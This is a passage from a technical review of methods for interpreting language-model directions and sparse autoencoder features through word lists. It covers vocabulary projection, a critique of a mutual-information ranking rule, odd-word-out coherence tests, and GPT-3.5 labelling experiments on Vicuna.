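Cosine similarity, by contrast, can overrate tokens with short embeddings. A token that the model rarely saw in training may have a short embedding whose direction is mostly noise, and dividing by its length gives the token as good a chance of reaching the list as any other.

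### Tokens that are close to everything

Cosine lists can also contain mostly the same tokens for every direction. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*, a post about a tool for labelling features of the model Gemma-2B, describes this problem from its author's earlier work on GPT-3. The tokens nearest to the average embedding, or centroid, were also the nearest to almost any other vector, so lists of the 100 closest tokens were much the same.

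The likely reason is that embeddings share a large common part. Write each embedding as μ + r, where μ is the centroid and r is specific to the token. Suppose μ has length 1, every r is perpendicular to it, and r has length 0.5 for a token near the centroid and 2 for an ordinary token. If the target is an ordinary token's embedding and its r is unrelated to the others, its cosine is 0.4 with the token near the centroid and 0.2 with another ordinary token. An ordinary token whose r has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's r reaches only 0.36, so it still ranks below the unrelated token near the centroid.

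*Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* corrects for this by choosing the tokens with the smallest value of

(1 − cos(i_w, v))ⁿ / (1 − cos(i_w, μ)),

where n is a power that the user sets. Tokens near the centroid have a tiny denominator, so they drop down the list. With n = 1, the related token in the example gets 1.16, the unrelated ordinary one 1.45, and the one near the centroid 5.7.

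A simpler correction is to subtract μ from every embedding before computing the cosine. This would not change the ranking by inner product, because (e_w − μ) · v = e_w · v − μ · v, and μ · v is the same for every word.

The tool worked best on features that respond to a particular word or sequence of letters. For more abstract features, users often had to adjust n and other settings somewhat before relevant tokens appeared. That makes the results hard to assess, because a user who already knows which passages activate a feature can keep adjusting until the list matches them. The list for one feature, which apparently responds to years, contained few numbers. A commenter suggested that a number such as 94 activates the feature only when the context makes a year likely, so the token alone is not close to the feature's direction.

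### Which words are eligible

A model's own vocabulary is the obvious set to rank, but it contains word fragments and near-duplicates. Tokenizers usually treat "math", "Math" and " math" with a leading space as different tokens, though these tend to have similar embeddings. One list in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* is "mathematical", "Mathematical", "mathematics", "math", "Mathematical". A reader learns little more about the feature from all five entries than from one. Merging such variants before taking the top K leaves room for other words.

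A custom vocabulary, such as the ShareGPT one in the 2023 Vicuna study, removes most fragments but adds a bias from its source. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, built a vocabulary from their sparse autoencoder's training set, 113 million tokens from collections of instructions and conversations. Specialised words that seldom occur in such text may be missing from the vocabulary. A feature for a specialised subject would still get K words, because the method always returns the K highest-scoring ones, but they would be the nearest available substitutes.

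Leaving out function words such as "the" and "of" often makes the lists easier to read, but a direction that represents grammar will then always appear to represent something else.

### Which end and which vector

A sparse autoencoder's feature can only have a positive strength, so it can only add its decoder direction. The top of the ranking therefore contains the words it promotes most, and the bottom contains the words it suppresses most. Shu and colleagues show lists from both ends. If a feature mainly makes certain words less likely, the bottom list is the informative one, and the top K words may have nothing in common.

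The model turns scores into probabilities based on the differences between them, so adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a feature raises the scores of most words by 0.5 but raises the score of "doctor" by only 0.3, "doctor" becomes less likely. A score of zero therefore does not separate the words a feature makes more likely from those it makes less likely.

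The choice between encoder and decoder vectors matters when features overlap. In the earlier example, medicine has the direction (1, 0), law has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the medicine feature's encoder row is (1, −0.75). Legal words score 0.6 on the decoder direction but 0 on the encoder row. The encoder's list therefore looks cleaner, but it doesn't show that the feature also raises the scores of legal words. The encoder row can also rank a word too highly because the word points away from law. A word with the embedding (0.8, −0.6) would score 1.25 on it, while medical words score 1.

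*Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* tried both vectors and found that they usually worked equally well, but with different settings. A commenter wondered whether the two would be identical in an autoencoder that reconstructed activations perfectly. They need not be, since the medicine and law autoencoder makes no errors and its vectors differ. Wu and colleagues avoid the choice by using tied weights, which give each feature a single vector for both encoding and decoding.

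### Early layers

Vocabulary projection is less reliable in early layers because later layers can change what a direction adds. Suppose medical words have embeddings along (1, 0) and legal words along (0, 1), and an early layer adds v = (1, 0). Projecting v gives a list of medical words. But if later layers turn v into (0.2, 0.9) before the output, adding v mainly raises the scores of legal words.

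One solution is to measure what the later layers do on average. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe a method called J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It estimates a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over many texts. Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. Each entry of J_ℓ records how much a small change in one coordinate at layer ℓ changes one coordinate at the end. Applied to a direction v, the score of word w becomes

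e_w · Γ J_ℓ v,

where Γ is the set of learned multipliers, one per coordinate, in the model's final normalisation step. That step also divides the whole activation by its overall size, but this affects every word's score equally and leaves the ranking alone. Leaving out Γ can change the ranking even in the last layer.

J-lens needs sample text, so it loses one of the main advantages of word lists. It also averages over contexts. If a direction promotes legal words in half of all texts and suppresses them in the other half, the average can be close to zero, and the direction's top words will then describe neither effect. Because the matrix describes small changes, it may be inaccurate for a feature that adds a large vector.

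These problems are relevant to the 2025 results because Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 8 of the 32 layers in Mistral-7B-Instruct and scored words by plain inner products with output embeddings. Another 24 layers come between those directions and the output. Some directions may pass through these layers largely intact, but we can't tell which from the formula.

### Concepts that span several tokens

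A ranking of tokens cannot contain "black hole" if the model splits the phrase into two tokens. In an example from Gong and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model probably has to represent "black hole" to get there. At layer 24, J-lens ranks the token "black" eighth. A reader who sees "black" in the list cannot tell whether it comes from black holes, black coffee or the colour.

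Adding or averaging the tokens' vectors gives a phrase a score, but it loses the order of the words, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. It also loses much of the meaning. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in five models, such as "airport", and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". They tested whether a vector built from the pieces was closer to the original word's direction than to those of the other 499 words. Averaging the pieces' vectors passed this test for 23.4% to 66.8% of the words, depending on the model.

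Their own method, Concept Lens, succeeded for 98.0% to 99.8%. To get a vector for a phrase, it puts the phrase into a fixed prompt, which consists of an instruction to remember a concept followed by a sentence saying that Paris is the capital of France. It takes the activations from the sentence about Paris, subtracts the usual activation at each position, and averages the results. Because that sentence never changes, the remaining differences should come mainly from the phrase.

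There are too many possible phrases to try them all, so Concept Lens starts with high-ranking tokens from J-lens as possible first words. It gives the model each token together with the original text and lets the model complete the phrase. It then scores each candidate phrase by how closely its vector, after conversion to the layer in question, matches the activation.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 sentences that referred to a concept only indirectly. They counted a sentence as a success if the concept ranked in the top ten at any layer within a band of middle layers. The average success rate across the five models was 36.6% with J-lens and 54.5% with a related method, R-lens. An earlier method that ranks a predefined list of concepts reached 21.7%. Most failures occurred because the right phrase was never a candidate. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the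 candidates, success rates rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%.

Concept Lens explains the activation for a particular text, but a dictionary direction has no accompanying text. The scoring step in Concept Lens would still work for directions, since a researcher could compare v with the vectors for any set of phrases. The search for candidates would have to change, because it uses the original text to complete each phrase. A researcher could use passages that activate the feature instead, but the choice of passages would then influence the list.

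The method picks first words using a ranking that leaves the output embeddings at their original lengths. For the final ranking, it rescales the vectors of phrases and single tokens to a common length, because the length of a phrase's vector depends on how the method built it and has no clear meaning.

### Frequency bias and the mutual-information rule

Wu and colleagues argue that frequency bias also affects text-excerpt explanations. They model text with a topic vector that drifts slightly between words, where each word's probability depends on the inner product of its embedding with the current topic vector. The log-probability of a text then includes one set of terms for the starting topic, which all N words share, and another for the N small drifts. They treat the starting topic as what the text is about and the drifts as "linguistic patterns", such as recurring phrases. They conclude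 that, because each text has one topic and N patterns, patterns dominate both the learned features and the passages that researchers collect to explain them.

It is doubtful that drifts correspond to linguistic patterns, because in the model they are random changes of topic with no connection to phrasing or grammar. The count doesn't settle this either, since a topic that lasts for N words can activate its feature N times.

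Their examples are more persuasive. For one feature, the five highest-activating passages all contained the phrase "Provide step", and for another they all ended in "again". By contrast, one of their word lists, labelled "Temporal concepts and sequences in narratives", consists of "previously", "suddenly", "repeated", "history", "once", "initially", "nearest", "already", "normally" and "originally". But the repetition in the passages might be accurate. If a feature responds only to "again", five passages that end in "again" explain it well, and a more varied list would be misleading.

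Ranking a fixed vocabulary means each word can appear only once in a list, but variants of a word can still take up several places. In another example from Wu and colleagues, the ten words include detect, detective, detected and detection. A common word that scores highly on every feature can also still appear on every list. Wu and colleagues therefore use mutual information to derive a rule that also accounts for how specific a word is to a feature.

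The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let C be the knowledge that a feature encodes and V′ a set of K words. Then

MI(V′; C) = H(C) − H(C | V′),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about C and H(C | V′) is the uncertainty that remains given the words. H(C) does not depend on the words, so the best set is the one with the lowest H(C | V′). Wu and colleagues write this as the set that maximises

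Σ_c Σ_{w in V′} p(c) p(w | c) log p(c | w),

where c runs over all the vectors that might express C.

They then assume that each feature encodes one unique piece of knowledge, so that its direction v_f has a probability of about 1 and every other vector about 0. The sum over c disappears, leaving

Σ_{w in V′} p(w | f) log p(f | w).

Each word contributes its own term, so the best set is simply the K words with the highest terms. Wu and colleagues estimate both probabilities from inner products:

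p(w | f) = exp(e_w · v_f) / Σ_{w′} exp(e_{w′} · v_f)

p(f | w) = exp(e_w · v_f) / Σ_{f′} exp(e_w · v_{f′})

The denominator sums over words in p(w | f) and over features in p(f | w). So a word that scores highly on every feature has a low p(f | w) for each, which is how the rule is supposed to penalise it.

### Testing the rule

The rule does not work as written. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and every term p(w | f) log p(f | w) is zero or negative. A word so irrelevant that p(w | f) is almost 0 can therefore score close to 0, the highest possible score.

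The autoencoder has 65,536 features, so a word equally related to all of them has p(f | w) = 1/65,536. If that word has p(w | f) = 0.00005, its term, using natural logarithms, is 0.00005 × (−11.09), or about −0.0006. A relevant word with p(w | f) = 0.01 and p(f | w) = 0.001, which is 66 times the uniform value, has a term of 0.01 × (−6.91), or about −0.07. The irrelevant word therefore ranks higher. To outrank it with the same p(w | f), the relevant word would need a p(f | w) of about 0.95.

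The problem is general. Write p for p(w | f) and q for p(f | w). If the inner product e_w · v_f rises slightly while all others stay the same, the word's term changes at the rate

p[(1 − p) ln q + 1 − q].

Since ln q never exceeds q − 1, this is negative whenever p is small, unless q is very close to 1. So a stronger connection between a word and a feature almost always lowers the word's score. Applied as written, the rule would select most of its words from the bottom of the ordinary ranking.

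The error comes from dropping H(C). For a single feature, the full mutual-information expression is

Σ_w p(w | f) [log p(f | w) − log p(f)].

Summed over the whole vocabulary, the probabilities p(w | f) add up to 1, so the part with log p(f) is a constant and dropping it is harmless. Summed over only K words, that part depends on how much probability those words have. Keeping it gives each word the score

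p(w | f) log [p(f | w) / p(f)],

which is positive when the word makes the feature more likely. If all features are equally likely to begin with, the relevant word now scores 0.01 × ln 65.5, or about 0.04, and the irrelevant one scores 0.

Wu and colleagues compare their rule to TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document. TF-IDF multiplies a word's frequency in the document by log(N/n), where N is the total number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. N serves the same purpose as the missing p(f). Without N, the logarithm would be −log n, and TF-IDF would also rank irrelevant words too highly.

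The assumption that each feature encodes one piece of knowledge causes a separate problem. If the feature's direction is already certain, H(C) is 0 and no set of words can reduce it, so the mutual information is always 0. Wu and colleagues then contradict the assumption by calculating p(f | w) as though all 65,536 features were possible. Redundancy also limits p(f | w), because if ten features have nearly identical directions, none of them can have a value much above 0.1, however specific a word is to the concept they share.

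The estimates also depend on the scale of the inner products. For one feature to have half of a word's probability, its inner product with the word must exceed those of the other 65,535 features by about 11. If the inner products differ by only 1 or 2, every p(f | w) is close to 0, and even the corrected rule barely separates specific words from general ones. Multiplying every direction by 10 would greatly change these probabilities but would not change a ranking by inner product alone.

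### What the experiments computed

The published lists may come from a different calculation. The preprint does not explain how Wu and colleagues coded the ranking. They could have sorted the terms in the opposite order, used only one of the two probabilities, or used plain inner products. They promised to release their code after the paper was accepted, but web searches found none. In February 2026, the preprint still had only its first version. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS lists *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* among its 2025 papers, with the same abstract but no formula or link to code. A later version of the survey by Shu and colleagues, which Wu co-wrote, repeats the objective with the same sign.

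The word lists are only weak evidence about whether the code followed the formula literally. Several contain words that clearly fit together, such as security, crime, detective and criminal, which seems to suggest that it did not. But the words at the bottom of a ranking can also share a theme, because they all point away from the direction.

Some words also recur on lists with unrelated labels. The paper's tables show 24 lists of about ten words, and "pros", "stake" and "composition" each appear on three of them. "Stake" is on the lists for music education, jazz and energy resources. If the vocabulary had 5,000 equally likely words, the chance of any word appearing on three lists would be about 8%. The examples are not a random sample, and two of those three subjects are related. Still, the rule should have removed unspecific words like these, so p(f | w) may have had little influence on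 the lists.

The paper's labelling and steering success rates therefore apply to whatever ranking the code produced and do not show that the mutual-information rule is sound.

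## Odd-word-out tests of whether a list hangs together

People can find a theme in almost any handful of words, so asking them whether a list makes sense is a weak check. In the word intrusion test, they instead try to pick out a word that was added to the list and doesn't belong, so their answers can be marked right or wrong. Chang and colleagues devised the test in 2009 for topic models, and researchers later used it on word embeddings. Each coordinate of an embedding gives every word a score, so researchers can test a coordinate the same way as a direction.

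1. Rank the vocabulary on one coordinate.
2. Take the top words, usually four.
3. Add an intruder, which is a word from the bottom half of this ranking that is in the top 10% on some other coordinate. The second condition keeps out words that would stand out only because they are rare or very specific.
4. Shuffle the five words and ask a judge which one does not belong.

One item in the studies below contains the words "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity". The intruder is "identity", which ranks near the top of another coordinate, along with "relationships" and "connections".

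A judge who guesses is right 20% of the time. If judges always find the intruder in coherent lists and guess on the rest, an accuracy of p means that (p − 0.2)/0.8 of the lists are coherent. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to half the lists, and 30% to one in eight. This is a rough guide, because real judges are often somewhere between certainty and guessing.

The test works better for comparing methods than for approving a single list, because when three judges all guess, at least two will find the intruder about 10% of the time.

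### Tests with human judges

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, used the test to check whether sparse coding makes embeddings easier to interpret. They took four sets of embeddings and made a sparse version of each. From each of the eight resulting sets, they tested the 25 coordinates on which words varied most, which gave 100 items for the original embeddings and 100 for the sparse ones. Three judges answered each item.

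Average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, and each judge improved by at least 10 points. The paper's text describes the 57% and 71% as agreement between judges, but its table lists them as accuracy. Agreement rose less, from 70% to 77%. The change is visible in the lists. One original coordinate had the top words *'ll*, *could*, *faced*, *lacking*, *seriously* and *scored*, while a sparse one had *fracture*, *breathing*, *wound*, *tissue* and *relief*. But the judges saw only the coordinates with the most variance, which may not be typical. For the largest embeddings, they saw 25 out of 3,000.

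Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) tested 300 randomly sampled coordinates from SPINE, a sparse autoencoder that turns existing word embeddings into sparse ones with 1,000 coordinates. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, answered each item, and the majority answer counted. SPINE scored 68% starting from GloVe embeddings and 75% starting from word2vec. The original embeddings scored 23% and 26%, hardly better than guessing.

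SPINE also did far better than Faruqui and colleagues' method, which scored 28% and 42%, but the choice of settings favoured SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of coherence that correlates with human judgements. For the older method, they used the recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for performance on word similarity.

The workers also agreed more often than their accuracy would suggest. On GloVe's original coordinates, all three chose the same word in 22% of items, compared with 4% expected from random guessing. The majority answer was right only 23% of the time, so much of that agreement must have been on wrong answers, perhaps because one of the top words often looked stranger than the intruder. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that a list is coherent.

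### Adding a name as a hint

Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, came closer to testing labels. The method expresses each word's embedding as a weighted sum of a few other embeddings, mostly from a fixed set of 3,000 words, so nearly every coordinate has a word as its name. Judges had to pick the odd word out of five. For the coordinate "ant", the words were beetle, insect, devote, bee and ants. Accuracy was 80% when judges saw only the five words and 84% when they also saw the coordinate's name.

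Templeton reports that this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.040). However, the published confidence intervals are about as wide as they would be for 750 independent answers. Each item had three judges, so there were probably only about 250 different items, which makes the benefit of the hint less certain than the p-value suggests.

A name can also help judges without describing the coordinate well. Templeton trained a classifier on film reviews, and it treated the coordinate named "shall" as a sign of a positive review, which seemed to make no sense. The coordinate's top words were henceforth, herein, hereafter, thereof and hereby, so it appears to represent a formal, old-fashioned tone. Judges would easily spot an intruder among those words, but someone who saw only the name might think of obligation or the future tense.

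### Why scores differ between studies

| Study and source embeddings | Original | Faruqui and colleagues' method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, four sets | 57% | 71% | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| Templeton, fastText | 31% | 77% | 80% |

Scores for the same method range from 28% to 77%, so a score means little outside its own study. The studies differ in their source embeddings and in several details of test design. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the coordinates with the most variance. Templeton chose words from the 20,000 most frequent, removed capitalised ones, and did not require the intruder to rank highly elsewhere.

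The number of coordinates probably also matters. Templeton gave the older method 3,000, while Subramanian and colleagues limited it to 1,000. Subramanian and colleagues found that their own embeddings became more coherent with 2,000 or more coordinates, but did much worse on other language tasks. Embeddings that score well on the intrusion test can therefore be less useful for other purposes.

The score also depends on which answers judges are allowed to give. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, compared SPINE with SINr, which builds a graph linking words that occur together, finds groups of closely linked words, and turns each group into a coordinate. They trained both methods on French news text with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. Each item had only three top words and an intruder, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being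 right. The judges, 19 master's students in language processing, could name one word, hesitate between two, or decline to name any.

The judges correctly named the intruder in 36% of cases for SPINE and 35% for SINr. They did not have to answer, so these figures are not directly comparable with SPINE's earlier 68% and 75%. When they named a single word, they were right about 72% of the time for SPINE and 74% for SINr. When they hesitated between two words, the pair included the intruder about two-thirds of the time for both methods, whereas a random pair would include it half the time.

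Prouteau and colleagues also give SINr a broader score of 62%, which they compare with word2vec's 26% in the SPINE study. The two figures measure different things, because the 62% includes cases in which the judge hesitated between two words and a few in which the judge thought all the words fitted. Their data support the more modest conclusion that SINr and SPINE did about equally well.

### Language models as judges

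Human judges are expensive when there are thousands of directions to test. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, instead used GPT-3.5 and, in a smaller test, GPT-4 to pick the odd word out. They trained word2vec embeddings with 512 coordinates, mostly on news text, and compared the original coordinates with components from independent component analysis and principal component analysis. They tested both ends of each coordinate or component, which gave 1,024 lists per method.

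GPT-3.5 tended to choose words at certain positions in the prompt. Musil and Mareček therefore asked it about each set of words five times, rotating the order so that the intruder appeared once in every position. They counted the intruder as found if the model chose it at least three times. A model that always picked the same position would choose the intruder only once and fail. A model that guessed at random each time would pass about 6% of the time, so the usual 20% baseline is probably too high for these results.

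| Judge | Original coordinates | Principal components | Independent components |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average of three | 31% | – | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | – | 51% |

Independent components were more coherent than the original coordinates in tests with both language models and people. But people were given the four most extreme words, while GPT-3.5 was given four drawn at random from the top 20. Similar averages also don't show that the same lists were coherent for both. Musil and Mareček say more work is needed to establish which prompts and models give reliable results.

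The result for principal components is discouraging for word lists based on them. Musil and Mareček suggest that principal component analysis puts as much information as possible into a few components and leaves the others as noise. If so, the first components might do better than the average. The 2023 Vicuna study used only the first 300 components in each layer, but it took them from feed-forward weights, so this test is only indirect evidence about its lists.

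### Components with one meaningful end

Musil and Mareček also found that independent components are usually interpretable at one end only. They assigned each word to the component on which it had its largest absolute value. In roughly 70% of components, more than 70% of the assigned words were at the same end. The words were more evenly split in the remaining components, which Musil and Mareček think mostly contain noise. GPT-3.5 also found more intruders at ends that had more assigned words (correlation 0.65).

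If only one end of each component has a theme, half of the 1,024 lists have none. Musil and Mareček therefore put the highest likely score at about 50%. But human judges who guess on the lists without a theme would still get a fifth of them right, which raises the limit to 60%. With the same correction for guessing, the human score of 42% corresponds to about 276 coherent lists, or just over half of the 512 components.

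Because a component's sign is arbitrary, a researcher who reads only the highest-scoring words will miss the theme of many components. Musil and Mareček therefore average the values of the words assigned to a component and flip the component's sign if the average is negative.

### Scores without a judge

Other researchers replace the judge with a calculation. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, use DistRatio, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2016. It compares the intruder's distance from the top words with the distances among the top words themselves. For coordinate i, with top words w₁ to w_K and intruder b,

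Intra_i = Σ_{j≠l} dist(w_j, w_l) / [K(K − 1)]

Inter_i = Σ_j dist(w_j, b) / K

DistRatio = (1/d) Σ_i Inter_i / Intra_i,

where d is the number of coordinates. Xia and Zhu's printed equations swap the first two definitions, but their explanation and results fit the version given here. A score of 1 means that the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from one another.

With K = 5, the original GloVe embeddings scored 0.99, Faruqui and colleagues' method 1.12 and SPINE 1.25. The human judges in the SPINE study ranked the three in the same order, which lends the measure some support. Xia and Zhu's own method scored 1.27, but they did not use human judges, so it is unclear whether people would notice the difference from SPINE.

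Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, object that such measures are computed directly from the embeddings and may not match human judgement. For example, words with short embeddings are close together in Euclidean distance even if their meanings are unrelated, so a list of them could get a good score.

Şenel and colleagues instead compare each coordinate with categories that people have drawn up. Their dataset, SEMCAT, has 110 categories, such as metals and cooking, with 91 words each on average. If category j contains the set of words S_j, and n_j is their number, its score at the top end of coordinate i is

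100 × |S_j ∩ V_i(λn_j)| / n_j,

where V_i(λn_j) is the set of the λn_j highest-ranked words. The score is the percentage of the category's words that appear in that set. The method does the same for the bottom end, keeps the best result over both ends and all categories, and averages these over the coordinates.

With λ = 5, the method checks the top 455 of 50,000 words for a category of 91 words. GloVe embeddings scored 12.0 and random vectors scored 5.1. A random ranking would put fewer than 1% of a category's words in the top 455 on average, but taking the best of 220 attempts raises the score. People looking for a theme in unrelated words have a similar advantage, because they can try many themes and keep the one that fits best.

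Category scores cover far more of the ranking than four words do, and the best-matching category can serve as a label. But the scores miss any concept that is not in the dataset, and they are low for narrow concepts. A coordinate that picked out ten kinds of bird and no other animals would score at most 11% on a category of 91 animals, even though a human judge would find the list coherent.

### Passing the test with the wrong label

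Judges can pass the intrusion test without working out what the top words share. One of Musil and Mareček's components represents the surnames of famous people called David. If the intruder were "window", a judge would spot it immediately and might label the list "surnames". If it were the surname of a famous person not called David, the judge would need to recognize that the other surnames belong to Davids. Researchers could therefore use the test to compare two labels by choosing an intruder that fits only one of them, which a random intruder would do only by chance.

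The test can also be too easy or too hard for reasons unrelated to the direction's meaning. Four spellings of "math" would make any intruder obvious. If a direction represents two clear concepts and the top four words include two from each, the intruder may not stand out. If all four come from one concept, the direction passes and the second concept goes unnoticed. Words further down the ranking could reveal it, but the judge never sees them. Drawing the words from the top 20, as Musil and Mareček did for GPT-3.5, helps a little.

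A coherent list is also no evidence that a model uses the direction. Suppose the direction is the output embedding of "doctor". Its top words would probably include "physician" and "nurse", and judges would easily spot an intruder, even if the model never added anything along that direction to an activation. Coherence doesn't mean that another training run would find the same directions, either. When Xia and Zhu trained SPINE twice, the top five coordinates overlapped by only 7%.

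### Tests on sparse autoencoder features

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapts the test to features in SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each item has four passages that activate the feature and one that activates only other features. A language model judge has to pick the odd one out. The test covers ten bands of activation strength, so it also checks whether the feature's weaker activations share a theme, which a test on top words cannot do. But the judge sees no output words, so the result is not evidence about the feature's projected word list.

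When the test uses passages, a score above chance may reflect a surface difference that has little to do with a shared concept. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran the test on a model of protein structure, showing the judge five short stretches of protein with marks where a feature was active. The position of the marks sometimes gave the intruder away, which added about 3 points to the judge's accuracy of 34.3%. On trials without this clue, a simple rule based on which amino acids were present found 37.1% of intruders, more than the judge did.

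In 5.8% of those trials, the feature was also active somewhere in the intruder, so the intruder partly belonged with the rest. For one feature this happened in 22 of 24 trials. Word tests usually avoid the problem by taking the intruder from the bottom half of the ranking. Musil and Mareček say only that the intruder had to rank highly on another component, so some of their intruders may have fitted the list.

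Other recent work uses the top words without an intruder. *fmxcoders* (2026) gives GPT-4o-mini a feature's most activating tokens with some surrounding text. The model rates from 0 to 1 how well the tokens form a concept and, separately, how far they share a surface pattern. A feature counts as semantic if it scores above 0.7 on the first scale and below 0.3 on the second. The second rating is useful for lists such as Vicuna's medical abbreviations, where a shared form could be mistaken for a shared meaning. But unlike an intrusion test, a rating has no correct answer and no known chance level, so a judge that finds a theme in every list would give high scores without anyone noticing.

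*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge to check an automatic classifier of word lists. The judge labeled each feature as semantic or not, given only its top five tokens from vocabulary projection. The paper reports that the judge's labels reliably matched the classifier's. But the sample contained only features that passed or failed all three of the classifier's thresholds, which left out the borderline features where the labels would be most likely to differ.

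## Labelling experiments with language models

In a labelling experiment, a language model has to name the theme of a word list, whereas an odd-word-out test can only show that the list has one. Xuansheng Wu led two labelling experiments, one in 2023 on principal components of the feed-forward weights in Vicuna and LLaMA, and one in 2025 on sparse autoencoder features from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Both studies report success rates but define success differently.

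### 9,600 lists per model

The Vicuna study took 300 components from each of 32 layers, which gave 9,600 lists of 15 ShareGPT words per model. Wu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to label each list, or to answer "Cannot Tell" if no concept covered a majority of the words. They repeated the labelling five times because its answers varied.

Any answer other than "Cannot Tell" counted as a success, so the rates measure how often GPT-3.5 offered a label, whether or not the label was right. The highest rate was 91.67%, for the first 30 components in layers 24 to 28. The paper's charts group the layers in fours, so this probably means 110 of 120 lists. For the first 300 components in Vicuna's middle layers, the rate was around 60%. LLaMA's rates were similar.

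Rates generally rose with depth but fell again in the last few layers, which is unexpected because vocabulary projection should work best close to the output. Wu and colleagues note that Millidge and Black saw no such drop in GPT-2, and infer that small and large models behave differently. The last layers may also deal more with spelling and word fragments, which are harder to sum up as a concept. The share of the study's labels that concern word form rises towards the output, which is consistent with this explanation.

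The 300 components account for 22.49% of the variance in a layer's weights, averaged over the layers. Vicuna's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so 300 perpendicular directions chosen at random would account for about 7.3%. The variance is spread so evenly that reaching 80% takes almost half of the components. Wu and colleagues treat the 22.49% as a reason to expect the first 300 components to be interpretable, but more than three-quarters of the variance lies in components that nobody labelled. Labelling rates were lower for components further down the ranking, so the rate for a whole layer would probably be below 60%.

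The prompt may also have encouraged GPT-3.5 to give a label rather than respond "Cannot Tell", because all five worked examples in the prompt ended in a label.

### Labels that name the wrong property

GPT-3.5 gave the label "Indonesian words" to this list from Vicuna's last layer: itu, desu, meu, Thu, baru, vacuum, -u, Shu, satu, Putu, fluctuation, individu, chihuahua, perpetuating, Abu. Four of the words are clearly Indonesian (itu, baru, satu and individu), and Putu and Abu could count as well. But "desu" is Japanese, "meu" is Portuguese, and "vacuum" and "chihuahua" are ordinary English words. All 15 contain the letter u, and 11 end with it.

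Another component in the same layer shares seven of these words, including itu, desu and baru. GPT-3.5 described that list as foreign languages, "possibly Japanese and French". The two labels name different languages even though the lists share nearly half their words.

At least three other published labels have the same problem. The counts of fitting words in the table are approximate because some words are ambiguous.

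| Layer and rank | GPT-3.5's label | Words that fit the label | Shared spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last, 42 | Indonesian words | 4 of 15 | 11 end in -u, all contain u |
| Last, 71 | Verbs in different languages | 7 of 15 | All 15 end in -en |
| Last, 102 | Occupations/jobs | 4 of 15 | 12 end in -or |
| First, 133 | Verbs | 5 of 15 | 14 end in -er |

The list labelled "occupations" includes juror and investor, but also tremor, flavor and scissor. The list labelled "verbs in different languages" includes citizen, teen and Karen. None of the four labels covers more than half of its list, so GPT-3.5 did not follow its instructions in any of these cases. A label describing a spelling pattern would have satisfied the instructions each time. Wu and colleagues present these tables as examples of good interpretations by GPT-3.5, so the error rate across all the lists could be higher.

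The custom vocabulary may be partly responsible. Many ShareGPT words are not single tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary, so their vectors have to be built from the vectors of their fragments. If "digitalen" and "behoeften" both contain the fragment "en", their vectors will be similar whatever the words mean. Shared fragments would also explain why "fluctuation" and "perpetuating" appear alongside "satu", since the direction might simply correspond to the fragment "u".

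Anyone with the model's weights could test the two explanations by scoring more words. The words "dengan" and "yang", which are very common in Indonesian and contain no u, should score highly if the direction represents Indonesian, while "emu" and "haiku" should score highly if it represents the letter u. This test requires only a few inner products and no new text, and it would catch many mistakes of this kind.

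### Conclusions drawn from the labels

Wu and colleagues used the labels to study how instruction tuning, the training that turned LLaMA into Vicuna, changes a model. They had GPT-3.5 sort each label by level of language and by the tasks it could be useful for. From LLaMA to Vicuna, the share of labels useful for writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5% and the share for coding rose from 28.6% to 29.5%, while the share for translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. They take the fall as a sign that tuning makes the model lose some knowledge of other languages. About 75% of labels in both models concerned meaning.

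GPT-3.5 sorted the labels without seeing the words, so the wrong labels affected its results. It classed "Indonesian words", "verbs in different languages" and "occupations/jobs" as matters of meaning, although spelling explains all three lists better. The true share of lists about meaning is therefore probably below 75%. GPT-3.5 also assigned the first two labels to translation. "Indonesian" is among the ten label words that declined most in the last four layers after tuning. If many of those labels really stood for the letter u, we can learn little about languages from the decline.

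The differences for writing, coding and translation are statistically significant at the 5% level. But the error margins appear to come from the five labelling runs, which all used the same lists. They show that the differences are larger than GPT-3.5's variation between runs, but not whether it makes the same mistakes in every run. In a second pair of models, Mistral and Mistral-Instruct, the shares for coding and maths rose significantly, but those for writing and translation did not change significantly.

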